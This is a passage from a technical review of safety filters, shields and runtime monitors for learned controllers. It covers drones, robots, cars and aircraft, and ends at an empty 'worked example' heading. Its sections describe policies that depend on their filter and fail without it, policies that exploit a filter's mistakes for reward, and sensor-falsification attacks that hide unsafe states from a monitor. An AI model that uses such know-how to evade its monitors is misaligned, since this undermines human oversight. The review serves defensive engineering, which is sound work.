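The first condition ensures that every executed action is safe, and the second ensures that the learner can get any safe action executed by proposing it. Both maximums therefore cover the same executed actions, so the equations are the same. They have only one solution because $\gamma$ is less than 1, so the best achievable score is also the same.

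Suppose a rover can accelerate, hold its speed or brake. Accelerating is unsafe, holding speed is worth 5 points in the long run, and braking is worth 3. If the filter replaces accelerating with braking, proposing to accelerate is also worth 3, and the best proposal is still worth 5. If an overcautious filter also replaces holding speed with braking, every proposal is worth 3, and training cannot recover the other 2 points.

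If the filter replaces accelerating with holding speed, proposing to accelerate is also worth 5. A policy that always tries to accelerate towards the obstacle is then optimal with the filter but crashes without it, so the theorem does not rule out a policy that depends completely on its filter.

It also describes only the best outcome that training could reach. The convergence result applies to algorithms that already have a convergence proof, such as Q-learning with a table of values, but training a large neural network usually lacks one.

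### Experiments with imperfect filters

Oh and colleagues note that standard numerical methods for computing the safe region do not scale beyond about six state variables. Their tests used a simulated car with 40 or 72 sensor measurements, so they trained a backup controller and a safety score by reinforcement learning instead.

The tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test environments. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall. One filter judged each proposal by the learned score. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup, and accepted the proposal only if the car reached a safe stop. The comparison policies trained without a filter. They used either SAC, with episodes that ended at the first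 violation, or CPO, a constrained method.

Over five seeds, the filter that simulated ahead allowed no violations in 100,000 training steps on Goal or 150,000 on Circle. The filter that relied on the score allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. Policies trained with the filters matched or exceeded the final reward of those trained without them. On Circle, the simulating filter gave the highest reward and the fastest learning. Oh and colleagues suggest it did so because an unfiltered car often hits the wall when it tries to go fast. On Goal, where the shortest path is often clear, the filter sped up learning less.

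These step counts don't include training the filter's backup, which took 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policies. The backup presumably also hit many simulated walls in training. However, one filter can be reused for many tasks as long as the car and the obstacles stay the same.

A filter's permissiveness matters more when the policy trains with the filter in place. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* trains the filter first and starts many of its practice runs close to failures that the filter can still avert. It favours states with high task reward, because overcaution there would most harm the policy that trains next. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the set of states in which each leaves the proposed action unchanged. A design with a larger set intervenes less often and still keeps its own safety guarantee.

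### A drone with its filter on and off

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig tested both conditions in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024). A simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone, had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds while obeying limits on position, speed and tilt. The filter planned 20 steps ahead and made the smallest change that kept a safe plan available.

During training, the filter corrected actions, the reward fell by a weight $\alpha$ times the squared size of each correction, and every episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. The comparison policies trained with none of these three changes, and some lost a fixed amount of reward at each step that broke a limit. The highest possible score was 250.

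| Training | Score, filter on | Score, filter off | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

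The best score with the filter on came from policies that nearly always failed without it. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 removed most of this dependence on the filter and lowered that score by only 3.4 points, which is small compared with a standard deviation of 14. With the filter off, however, the standard deviation at $\alpha = 10$ was 50, so some flights still went badly.

Policies could also score well without the filter and still fly unsafely. Every group broke limits once the filter was off, though larger penalties led to fewer violations. The policies that had never trained with a filter scored higher without one, probably because the figure-eight extended slightly past the position limit, so a drone would have to break the limit to follow it exactly and earn the most reward.

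Training with the filter made each step about five times slower in this simulation, because the filter solves a planning problem at every step. However, policies trained with filtered actions and safe starting states passed a score of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than with ordinary training. They also flew more smoothly, because their actions conflicted with the filter less.

In five real flights per method, training with the filter at $\alpha = 1$ raised the score from 263.5 to 316.1, out of a maximum of 375. But a policy trained without a filter and with a penalty for violations reached 311.7, so most of the gain did not require training with the filter. The real drone also differed more from the filter's model. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the filter's error allowance at 0.0515, although they had measured errors as large as 0.1267, so the guarantee did not cover all the errors they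 had measured.

### Shields in training, and what removing them did

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) provides software for shields that let the learner choose only from safe actions, and tests it in two grid worlds. The learner's chosen action is always executed, so corrections cannot distort the learning signal.

Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with and without shields in two grids, averaging five runs per setting. In the first, the agent crossed slippery tiles next to lava. Shields that allowed a risk of 1% or 0.1% led to high rewards early in training with few falls. Without a shield, the agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In the second grid, a patrolling opponent tried to catch the agent. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal quickly, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture. Pranger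 and Könighofer never removed the shield after training. An agent trained this way gets no experience of the forbidden actions, so there is little reason to expect it to avoid them without the shield.

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies to choose both a command and how long to hold it. Holding a command longer reduces computing and communication. If the predicted tilt at the end of the interval was too large, an enforcer substituted a conventional controller's command and the shortest interval, and the policy lost reward.

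Removing both the enforcer and this penalty shortened the average interval from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pendulum on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a drone moving in a vertical plane. The experiment appears to have trained separate policies without the enforcer, so it measures the enforcer's value during training, not what happens to a finished policy when the enforcer stops.

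Replacing the enforcer with an adjustable penalty also worked less well on these three systems. Intervals were 21% to 52% shorter, and the drone exceeded its tilt threshold on 35% of steps. Haroon and colleagues report zero such steps with the enforcer "by construction". Their proof supports a weaker claim, because it covers an energy-like total for the linearised system and allows the tilt itself to grow temporarily.

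Good test results may reveal little about an enforcer. In one example, a drone with 12 state variables had a backup controller that held each command for 0.04 seconds, long enough for errors to grow by up to 19% per update in the linearised model. The backup therefore could not be relied on to stabilise the drone. The trained policy never triggered the backup in the reported tests, even with the drone's mass changed by 30%, so the tests did not reveal the problem. A policy trained with only the adjustable penalty did equally well.

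An enforcer may also cover only some of a component's outputs. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, trained a planner for a simulated drifting car. The planner chose how sharply the car should turn and estimated the grip of the road. A safety filter corrected the turn, both in training and in use, but the grip estimate went to the controller without passing through the filter.

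### Training robots to compete inside a filter

When another player can deliberately provoke mistakes, an enforcer has to anticipate that player's actions too. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) test a method for this, called Safety to Competence, in a game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each robot tries to reach the other's touchdown line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot moving faster towards the other is considered to have caused the collision.

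The first stage trains the filter without regard to touchdowns. A backup policy learns to keep its robot safe while an adversary learns to make it fail. Alongside them, a third network, the safety critic, learns to estimate how safe each action is against a worst-case opponent. The finished filter allows a proposed action if the critic rates it as safe. Otherwise, the filter searches for a nearby action that the critic rates as safe, and uses the backup policy if it finds none.

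In the second stage, both players' task policies train against each other with the filter in place. A touchdown earns a point and conceding one loses a point, with an extra reward for movement that fades out after 1,000 rounds of training. A policy is not penalised when the filter intervenes. About a third of the simulated games use an older version of the opponent, usually one that wins about half the time, so that the policy does not adapt to a single rival. The robot then plays using the task policy and the same filter.

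Wu and colleagues extend the perfect-filter theorem to this setting. They prove that a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game, played through the same perfect filters, is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game when both players are limited to safe policies. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. If a player had a better safe policy in the original game, it could propose the same actions in the filtered game. The filter would leave them unchanged and the player would do better there too, so the filtered game could not have been in equilibrium. The result does not cover an opponent willing to play unsafely.

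The eight comparison methods came from four ways of training without a filter, each tested with and without the finished filter added afterwards. The table gives percentages, and arrows show the effect of adding the filter. In the attack–defence game, one robot has to reach a line before time runs out while the other tries to stop it.

| Training method | Wins, touchdown game | Games without a violation, touchdown game | Wins, attack–defence game |
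|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to Competence | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 |
| Adjustable penalty | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 |

Adding the filter after training made every method safer in the touchdown game but hardly changed the win rates. In the attack–defence game, it lowered the win rates of three of the four methods by 10 to 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had not learned to work with the filter and kept proposing actions that it blocked. This is the strongest evidence here for training with a permanent enforcer, because the filter was the same in each case and only the training differed.

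Safety to Competence was also hard to beat. Against its strongest opponent, its loss rate exceeded its win rate by 11 percentage points, compared with 54 to 75 points for the other methods against theirs. The opponents all came from the nine methods in the tournament, so one trained specifically to beat Safety to Competence might do better.

In hardware tests, a Unitree Go2 robot played the attack–defence game against a person, with ten trials per role. The Safety to Competence robot scored in seven trials as attacker and defended successfully in seven. The next best robot, trained with episodes that ended at a violation, succeeded in five and six. Those gaps could easily be due to chance. None of the comparison robots had a filter, so the hardware tests also cannot separate the benefit of training with a filter from the benefit of having one at run time. The CPO robot had no violations in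 ten defensive trials, but it stayed out of the person's way and never stopped an attack.

### The guarantee that a learned filter loses

Both theorems assume a perfect filter, but a learned filter can reject safe actions, which may keep the policy from reaching the best safe performance, or accept unsafe ones, which can let the system fail. Safety to Competence reports safety violations in 10% of its simulated touchdown games and in three of its 20 hardware trials, all with the filter running throughout. A perfect filter would have prevented all of these violations, even against a reckless opponent. Wu and colleagues leave open how far play can fall short of equilibrium when the filter is only approximately right.

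A filter can keep its safety guarantee even when part of it is learned. The simulating filter of Oh and colleagues checked its learned backup's manoeuvre before accepting each proposed action. If the simulation was accurate, a poor backup would make the filter overcautious but not unsafe. In their other filter, and in Safety to Competence, the decision depended directly on a learned score, so an error in the score could let a dangerous action through.

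Training a policy inside such a filter could make these errors matter more. If the filter wrongly accepts a dangerous shortcut that earns more reward, the policy will tend to find it. In the touchdown game, a violation loses the game, which discourages the policy from exploiting the filter's mistakes. A task reward that doesn't penalise violations would not discourage this.

### When dependence is worth accepting

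The evidence that policies depend on the enforcer came from switching it off, while the perfect-filter theorem applies to a policy and filter that always run together. A policy can therefore work very well with the enforcer running but behave very badly without it. How much its behaviour without the enforcer matters depends on how often the enforcer will be missing and how much harm the policy does then.

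The 2D docking results of Hamilton and colleagues allow a rough calculation. With the simulation-based switch, turning the enforcer off cut success from 92% to 34% for unpenalised agents and from 73% to 46% for penalised ones. If the enforcer is off for a fraction $q$ of runs, the two groups are equally successful when

$$0.92 - 0.58q = 0.73 - 0.27q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{0.19}{0.31} \approx 0.61.$$

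The dependent agents would therefore dock more often than the penalised agents unless the enforcer was off in more than about 61% of runs. If it was off in 1% of runs, the dependent agents would dock in about 91% of runs and the penalised agents in about 73%.

This calculation ranks the agents by task success and ignores harm, such as speeding on the way. By total score, which deducts points for speeding, the unpenalised agents averaged 2.02 with the enforcer on and −22.39 with it off, and the penalised agents 1.82 and −17.99. The break-even point falls to

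$$q = \frac{2.02 - 1.82}{(2.02 + 22.39) - (1.82 + 17.99)} = \frac{0.20}{4.60} \approx 0.04.$$

So counting speeding lowers the threshold from 61% to about 4%, and a heavier deduction for speeding would lower it further.

Both figures are uncertain because success rates varied widely between similar groups of agents. If the penalised agents' true success rates were 10 percentage points higher in both conditions, the first threshold would fall from 61% to 29%. The calculation also assumes that the enforcer is off for whole runs, and that it is off no more often in difficult runs than in easy ones.

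There was no trade-off with a different enforcer, the switch that used a stored safe region. Penalised agents docked slightly more often than unpenalised ones, succeeding in 88% of runs with the enforcer on and 89% with it off. With it off, penalised agents broke a limit on about 1.2 steps per run, compared with 155 for unpenalised agents.

The 3D results with the simulation-based switch favour the penalty, since penalised agents docked far more often than unpenalised agents whether the enforcer was on or off. This is consistent with the perfect-filter theorem, which concerns the best policy that training could find rather than the policy it actually finds. The enforcer was also imperfect, since unpenalised agents averaged −33.29 points with it running, which implies frequent speeding.

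## Keeping protection when the enforcer itself fails

An enforcer can fail at any point between reading the sensors and sending a command to the motors. The table lists the main faults in the order they would occur during one pass through the enforcement loop.

| Fault | Symptom | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or hostile sensor data | Dangerous actions pass because the readings look safe | Extra sensors, some of them out of an attacker's reach | Hardware, and interventions when readings conflict |
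| Late data | The verdict applies to a state that has already changed | A shield computed for the longest expected delay | Earlier and more frequent interventions |
| Wrong model of the world | Approved actions have unexpected results | Ranges of probabilities, updated from new data | A lot of data, and caution until it arrives |
| Monitor errs or misses its deadline | An unsafe action passes, or no verdict comes | A fallback whenever the verdict is late or uncertain | Lost performance, and cases for people to review |
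| Backup does not work | The takeover itself causes an accident | A check of each backup plan before the system relies on it | Heavy computing at every step |
| Enforcer crashes | The motors receive no commands, or unchecked ones | Separate hardware and a timer that triggers a fallback | Hardware, and some false alarms |

*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025) sorts faults in computer-controlled machines by whether they corrupt values, disturb timing or make the controller's model wrong. One remedy rarely covers several of these kinds of fault. For example, a detector that compares sensors with one another may miss an attack that changes how the machine moves.

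### Wrong or hostile sensor data

Attackers do not always need access to a machine's software. Bulusu describes an attack in which a single tone makes a drone's gyroscope resonate. The gyroscope then reports false rotation, and the controller destabilises the drone by acting on it. If the enforcer reads the same gyroscope, it receives the same false data, so the controller and the enforcer can fail from a shared cause.

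Suppose a rover has two sensors pointing at the same obstacle, and an attacker may control one of them. If they read 30 cm and 200 cm, the monitor cannot determine which is false. With a third sensor, the monitor can take a majority vote, because the two uncompromised sensors should agree. In general, tolerating $q$ compromised sensors requires at least $2q+1$ sensors of the same quantity. Voting suits sensors better than the controller upgrades that Sha and colleagues considered, because a new controller is supposed to differ from the old one.

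Most systems measure many different quantities, so a simple vote is impossible. Al-Eryani's *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (October 2026) shows that a monitor can still do its job when an attacker controls $q$ measurement channels if, after removing any $2q$ channels, the remaining ones, observed over time, still determine the system's state. The number is $2q$ because the attacker could otherwise falsify $q$ channels so that all the readings fit both the true explanation and one in which a different $q$ channels are false and the system looks safe.

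If the condition holds, a monitor can keep the system safe without interrupting the learned component while the system is well inside its limits. If the condition fails and the learned component can push the system in the direction that the attacker can hide, no monitor can do both, even with more computing power or a better detector, because the safe and unsafe cases produce identical readings. The proof assumes noise-free measurements, an instantaneous switch, and a backup controller that works once it has control. The last assumption might not hold if the backup reads the same corrupted channels.

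Al-Eryani tested the idea on a simulated ring of six mobile-network cells, where a learned controller balances the load and a deviation of 1 means overload. The monitor had six channels derived from phones' reports and two counters inside the base stations. The attacker controlled two channels, one more than this arrangement tolerates.

| Monitor's rule | Largest deviation | Backup takes over |
|---|---|---|
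| Accept one explanation, which the attacker picks (fail open) | 52.9 | Never |
| Fall back when it cannot settle on an explanation (fail closed) | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Fall back when any explanation is near the limit | 0.580 | Step 13 |
| The same, but using an estimate several steps old | 18.5 | Step 18 |

Considering every explanation kept the network safe and let the learned controller run longer than failing closed did. The last row shows that even this rule fails if the monitor does not carry its estimate forward to the present. The attacker can also still force a takeover at will by pushing the load towards the limit, so the rule prevents the safety failure but lets the attacker cause a loss of service instead.

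Trusted sensors were the most effective defence. With a third counter inside the base stations, the trusted channels could determine the state alone, so the system could tolerate all six phone-derived channels being hostile at once. The best placement for the counters was hard to predict. In one comparison, the system tolerated two hostile channels with two adjacent counters, but only one with two widely spaced counters. Narrowing the rule to limit the total load instead of the load in each cell also helped, allowing the system to tolerate three hostile channels among the original eight.

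Noise adds a second requirement. Let $\gamma$ measure how clearly the channels that are left after any $2q$ are removed reveal differences that matter for safety, and let $\bar v$ bound the total noise in the readings. Suppose the learned component should run undisturbed up to a deviation of $\tau_0$, and the monitor triggers at $\tau$. A monitor that considers every explanation avoids needless takeovers only if

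$$\gamma \ge \frac{2\bar v}{\tau-\tau_0}.$$

The simulated network had $\gamma = 0.913$, $\tau_0=0.20$ and $\tau=0.30$, so it could tolerate noise up to about 0.046. With more noise than that, the monitor would remain safe but might take control from a component that was behaving correctly.

Earlier work treated a monitor's mistakes as random. Al-Eryani credits Kaczmarek with the strongest guarantee based on this assumption, which uses a monitor's measured miss rate, false alarm rate and detection delays to bound the risk of failure over a fixed period. If a monitor randomly missed a hazard in one check out of 100, a hazard that lasted for five checks would escape them all once in ten billion times. But an attacker who has made the hazard invisible to the monitor will defeat all five. Measured error rates are therefore useful against noise and wear but can be meaningless against an attack.

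The attack requires an accurate model of the system. The false readings left detectable traces in 92% of trials when the attacker's model was off by 1%, and in 76% when it was off by 0.5%. An operator could not rely on these traces to detect an attack, since an attacker may be able to refine the model.

### Late data

Sensing, communication and computation take time, so a monitor usually checks a state that has already passed. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, compute shields that account for this delay. Such a shield has access to the state from $\delta$ steps ago and the actions the system has taken since, but not to what other agents have done in the meantime. It must therefore permit only actions that are safe in every state that might have resulted.

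A known delay would make little difference to a rover among fixed obstacles, because its own actions determine where it is now. The delay becomes a problem when obstacles move. In one test, a pedestrian could move one metre in any direction during each half-second step, so with a delay of three steps, a person last seen eight metres away might be only five away.

Computing the shield directly for a long delay takes a lot of computation, since the number of cases can grow exponentially. The algorithm therefore first solves the game with no delay. If the shield cannot guarantee safety from a state using current information, it cannot do so using delayed information either, so the algorithm deletes such states before solving for a delay of one step. It then repeats the process, adding one step of delay each time. When the shield has to replace an action, it can choose the safe action that leaves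 the system the most steps away from danger, averaged over the possible states.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driving program. In one scenario the car met another car at an intersection without signals, and in the other it approached people at a crosswalk. The shields prevented every collision. As the delay grew, they braked earlier, and they also switched on and off more often because they were built to guard against dangerous moves that the other car usually did not make. Computing the crosswalk shield took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. The simulated car sometimes entered states in which the shield had no safe action, because the shield's model rounded positions and speeds. No accident followed, but the shield's guarantee did not cover those states.

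A simpler test measured the effect of delay. A robot collected treasures in a grid while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions. As the delay rose from zero to three steps, the average score over 2,000 steps fell from 42.5 to 26.8, and interventions rose from 91 to 122. The designer also has to know the longest possible delay, because the guarantee no longer holds if data arrives later.

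### How long a monitor may wait between checks

Checking constantly uses up computing power, battery and network capacity. Malik (2026), in *CIPS*, gives a rule for how long a safety check stays valid, based on how fast the situation can deteriorate. Suppose a car must stay at least $d_{\min}$ behind the one in front, the gap is $d$, it can close at no more than $L$ metres per second, and an update takes $\ell$ seconds to arrive. The system can wait for

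$$T = \frac{d-d_{\min}}{L}-\ell$$

seconds before requesting the next update. Malik's example has a minimum of 3.0 metres, a closing speed of at most 8.5 metres per second and a transmission time of 0.1 seconds. At a gap of 20 metres, the wait could be 1.9 seconds.

If the monitor instead checks every 0.3 seconds, the gap can shrink by 2.55 metres between checks, so Malik raises the threshold from 3.0 to 5.55 metres. That is enough only if the system can predict the crossing and request an update in advance. In Malik's procedure, however, the system requests an update only after the first check that finds the gap below the threshold. The gap could be 5.55 metres at one check and 3.0 metres at the next, then shrink by another 0.85 metres during transmission. A monitor that only reacts would therefore need a threshold of 6.4 metres plus the car's braking distance, which the framework leaves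 out because it treats an update as restoring safety at once.

Choosing the worst case requires similar care when there are several sources of error. Malik's other example is a drone that may stray up to 1.5 metres from its path before it has to work out its position again. After $t$ seconds it may have drifted by $0.55t$ metres, and sensor noise may account for $0.95\sqrt t$ metres. Malik uses the larger of the two, which reaches the limit after about 2.5 seconds. But if the drift and the noise push the drone the same way, the total reaches 1.5 metres after one second.

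### Shields for uncertain probabilities

An enforcer with a wrong model can fail even when its readings are accurate and on time. Probabilistic shields are vulnerable to this because designers usually have to estimate the probabilities from data. If an action has caused no accidents in 100 trials, the best single estimate of its risk is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval allows for a risk of up to 3.6%. If the model contains 1,000 such unknowns and the designer wants 95% confidence that all the intervals are right at once, the upper limit for that action rises to about 10%.

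Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield for the worst probabilities within such intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, any policy that obeys the shield stays within the permitted risk. The shield also allows every policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the intervals, provided its calculation of the lowest achievable risk is exact.

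This is consistent with Heck and colleagues' proof that no shield can both keep every agent within a risk limit and avoid interfering with any safe agent, because here the agent must commit in advance to how it will divide its allowed risk. In the example with two rooms and a 50% limit, the agent would declare before the coin toss that it will take all of its allowed risk in the left room and none in the right. The shield can then permit the bad door on the left and block it on the right.

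Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shields on two versions of each of three small tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. Their shields met the safety requirement throughout. Shields based on single estimates often earned more reward but frequently broke the requirement when data was limited. With few samples, however, agents using the more cautious shields earned less, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to meet the requirement. Each safety figure came from only 15 test episodes for each of three random seeds, so the tests could have missed small breaches. Sampling every action in every state also requires a simulator, since trying them all on a real machine would be dangerous.

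### Updating a shield from new data

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect the data while the agent learns. The designer has to know which outcomes each action can have, but not how likely they are. After every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the probabilities and recomputes the shield. The shield permits actions that have at least a 95% chance of keeping the agent safe for the next 100 steps. If no action meets that threshold, it permits those whose chance is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

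In this arrangement, a cautious shield blocks actions it has no data about, so it never gets the data that would show them to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of steps. This deliberately leaves the agent unprotected on those steps, so the method is unsuitable for training where a single mistake would be a disaster.

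The shields often made agents much safer. In a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policies trained without a shield were unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, compared with 3.9% for those trained with an adaptive shield. The policies trained with the shield also earned a lower average reward, 8.27 compared with 30.35.

Updating the shield more often did not reliably improve results. In a task where the agent had to get past a predator, updating every 250 episodes led to final policies that were unsafe in 9.7% of episodes and had an average reward of −10.74. With updates every 1,500 episodes, the final policies were unsafe in 3.7% of episodes and averaged 6.17. In the gravity task, the most frequent updates did produce the safest policies, but these received almost no reward. Brorholt and colleagues point out that a large change in the shield effectively puts the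 agent in a different environment, so its performance drops until it adapts.

Caution also backfired in an aircraft task, where the shield treated a familiar but imperfect route as safer than alternatives it had little data on, and kept the agent on that route. Looking too few steps ahead was dangerous as well. One task offered a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of disaster, each 100 steps long. Shields that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let the agent learn to take the risky road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. No episodes were unsafe when the shield looked ahead 100 steps or more.

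### A monitor that errs

When nobody has a usable model of the system, developers can train the monitor, but a trained monitor makes mistakes. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, paired a trained attack detector with an auxiliary policy that acts as the backup. They first searched for small changes to a machine's position or motion that would make its existing controller fail. They used the safe and unsafe runs from this search to train the detector to recognise states that lead to failure. The auxiliary policy then learned to return the machine to states that the detector considered safe, and earned an extra reward for staying far from any safety limit. In use, the original controller acts unless the detector raises an alarm.

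They tested this on 20 trained controllers. The defence succeeded against every attack on a pendulum, a helicopter and two groups of cars, and against 96.4% of attacks on a simulated F-16. For the walking and hopping robots, its success rate ranged from 82.6% to 97.9%. A separate measure appears to show how much rarer successful attacks became when the search targeted the defended controller. For the humanoid robot, that improvement was only 23%. If that reading is right, an attacker who adapts to the detector can still find many attacks that it misses.

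The attacks in this experiment physically moved the machine, as a bump or a gust might, and the detector received accurate readings of the result. The success rates therefore do not apply to an attacker who falsifies the readings.

Developers can also use a monitor that reports its own uncertainty. In *The Alignment Flywheel*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose blocking or halting an action and sending the case for review when the monitor is unsure of its verdict, or when people have not yet checked enough cases of that type. If a review finds a mistake, developers correct the monitor instead of retraining the learned component. They release the correction as a signed, numbered version, try it on part of the fleet first, and return to the previous version if it causes new problems. The method shortens the time a known mistake stays in use, but it needs human reviewers and does not address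 cases where the monitor is confident but wrong.

### Black-Box Simplex

The original Simplex design relies on a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. Such a proof is often out of reach when the system is complicated or the backup is itself a neural network. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the proof with a check of each plan that the backup produces. At every step:

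1. The learned component proposes an action.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that starts with this action and continues with its own, such as braking to a stop.
3. The monitor simulates the entire plan. It accepts the plan only if the system stays safe throughout and could then repeat the last command forever without danger.
4. An accepted plan replaces the one in storage. If the plan fails the check, or the monitor runs out of time, the old plan stays.
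5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it, unless it is the only one left.

When the new plan passes, its first command is the learned component's own action, so the component keeps control. When the new plan fails, the system continues with a plan that passed earlier. The system therefore always has a safe plan to follow, provided it starts with one in storage and only another safe plan can replace it. This safety proof requires the monitor and its model of the system to be reliable, but not the learned component or the backup.

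A poor backup still affects performance, because the monitor rejects a good action if the backup cannot find a safe plan that begins with it. To avoid all unnecessary interference, the backup must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must recognise that plan as safe.

In the first simulation, robots started around a circle and each had to reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units from the others. Mehmood and colleagues cut short the backup's calculations so that it sometimes produced unsafe plans. With seven robots, the backup produced a plan at step 11 that would have sent two robots across each other's paths. The monitor rejected it, and the stored plan led all the robots safely out of the circle. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten plans, but all the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart.

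A stored plan is a fixed list of commands that does not respond to new readings, so small errors can grow as the system carries it out. To account for these errors, the monitor can calculate every position the robots might reach. This calculation took about two milliseconds for seven robots with simple equations of motion.

In the second simulation, F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle from evenly spaced points around it. The backup consisted of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft, which Mehmood and colleagues adapted to larger groups. They compared the networks alone with Black-Box Simplex, which enforced a separation of 1,500 feet.

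| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but forced much wider detours than necessary. With 15, the aircraft under Black-Box Simplex flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

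These results come from a model in which the monitor's predictions were accurate. Speed would also be a problem in practice. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, but with 15 aircraft, a single processor could simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. If the enforcer ran out of time, it would remain safe by following the stored plan, but the learned component would rarely be in control. A working system would need faster code or several processors.

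### When the enforcer crashes

The safety proof for Black-Box Simplex assumes that the monitor keeps running. Mehmood and colleagues recommend putting the unverified controllers on dedicated hardware, so that a controller error cannot crash the operating system the monitor runs on. They also set a time limit for each controller, in case it gets stuck and sends nothing.

The enforcer needs similar supervision. Engineers commonly use a watchdog, a timer that a program must keep resetting. If the enforcer crashes and the resets stop, the watchdog triggers a fallback. The fallback has to work without the enforcer, so a device near the motors, with its own power supply, would have to store a copy of the last checked plan. A watchdog detects missing resets but not incorrect outputs, and an enforcer that is only slow may also trigger the fallback.

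A second enforcer can cover some crashes and some wrong decisions. If either enforcer can block an action, fewer unsafe actions get through but unnecessary interventions become more common. Requiring both to reject an action before it is blocked has the opposite effect. Running two copies of the same program helps when a computer breaks but not when the program contains a mistake, because both copies contain it. Two different programs that read the same sensor are still both affected by its faults. A second enforcer is most useful when it has its own hardware, software and sensors, but this is also the most expensive arrangement.

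### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose that when the enforcer reaches no verdict, the proposed action is unsafe with probability $p$ and would then cause harm $H$, while falling back causes a loss $c$. Failing open makes sense only if $pH < c$. This $p$ may be much higher than the usual probability of an unsafe action, since unfamiliar situations tend to cause both the enforcer and the learned component to fail. An attacker who can disable the enforcer at will can make $p$ close to 1.

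Failing closed is harder to justify when stopping can cause an accident. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car's fallback should steer to the side of the road before it stops, and that a drone should fly to the nearest emergency landing site. In their F-16 simulation, the initially stored safe plan was to fly in circles.

Some fallbacks are safe only for a limited time. Turning off an artificial pancreas prevents an overdose of insulin, but a person with type 1 diabetes will become dangerously ill if it stays off too long. A circling aircraft eventually runs out of fuel. These fallbacks need an alarm and a way for someone to take over before the time is up.

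The same problem arises when the system only gives advice. In an example from Malomgré and Simoens, a patient reports a possible side effect and asks whether to keep taking a drug, and an AI assistant drafts the reply. If the monitor's result is uncertain, the system sends the question to a clinician instead of answering. Blocking the reply without telling anyone would also count as failing closed, but the patient might then continue to take a harmful drug or stop taking a necessary one.

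Failing open is easier to defend when a competent person is already in control and the enforcer is only a safeguard. If an F-16's ground-collision system shuts down, the pilot can keep flying as before, whereas a faulty system that took the controls could cause the crash it was meant to prevent. A learned component that has come to depend on its enforcer can't be relied on to act safely without it, so a designer who trains a component without penalties for interventions also needs a fallback for when the enforcer fails.

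## Working out how much safety the pair adds

For an unsafe action to get through, two things have to go wrong on the same occasion. The learned component has to propose the action, and the enforcer has to fail to stop it. Let $U$ be an unsafe proposal and $M$ a missed intervention, which includes cases where the backup takes over but fails. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(U) \times P(M \mid U).$$

The second factor is the enforcer's miss rate on this component's unsafe proposals, in the situations that led to them. Developers often measure something easier, such as the miss rate on unsafe actions invented by testers, with every sensor working. Multiplying that rate by $P(U)$ can greatly underestimate the harm because of shared-cause failures.

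### A worked example

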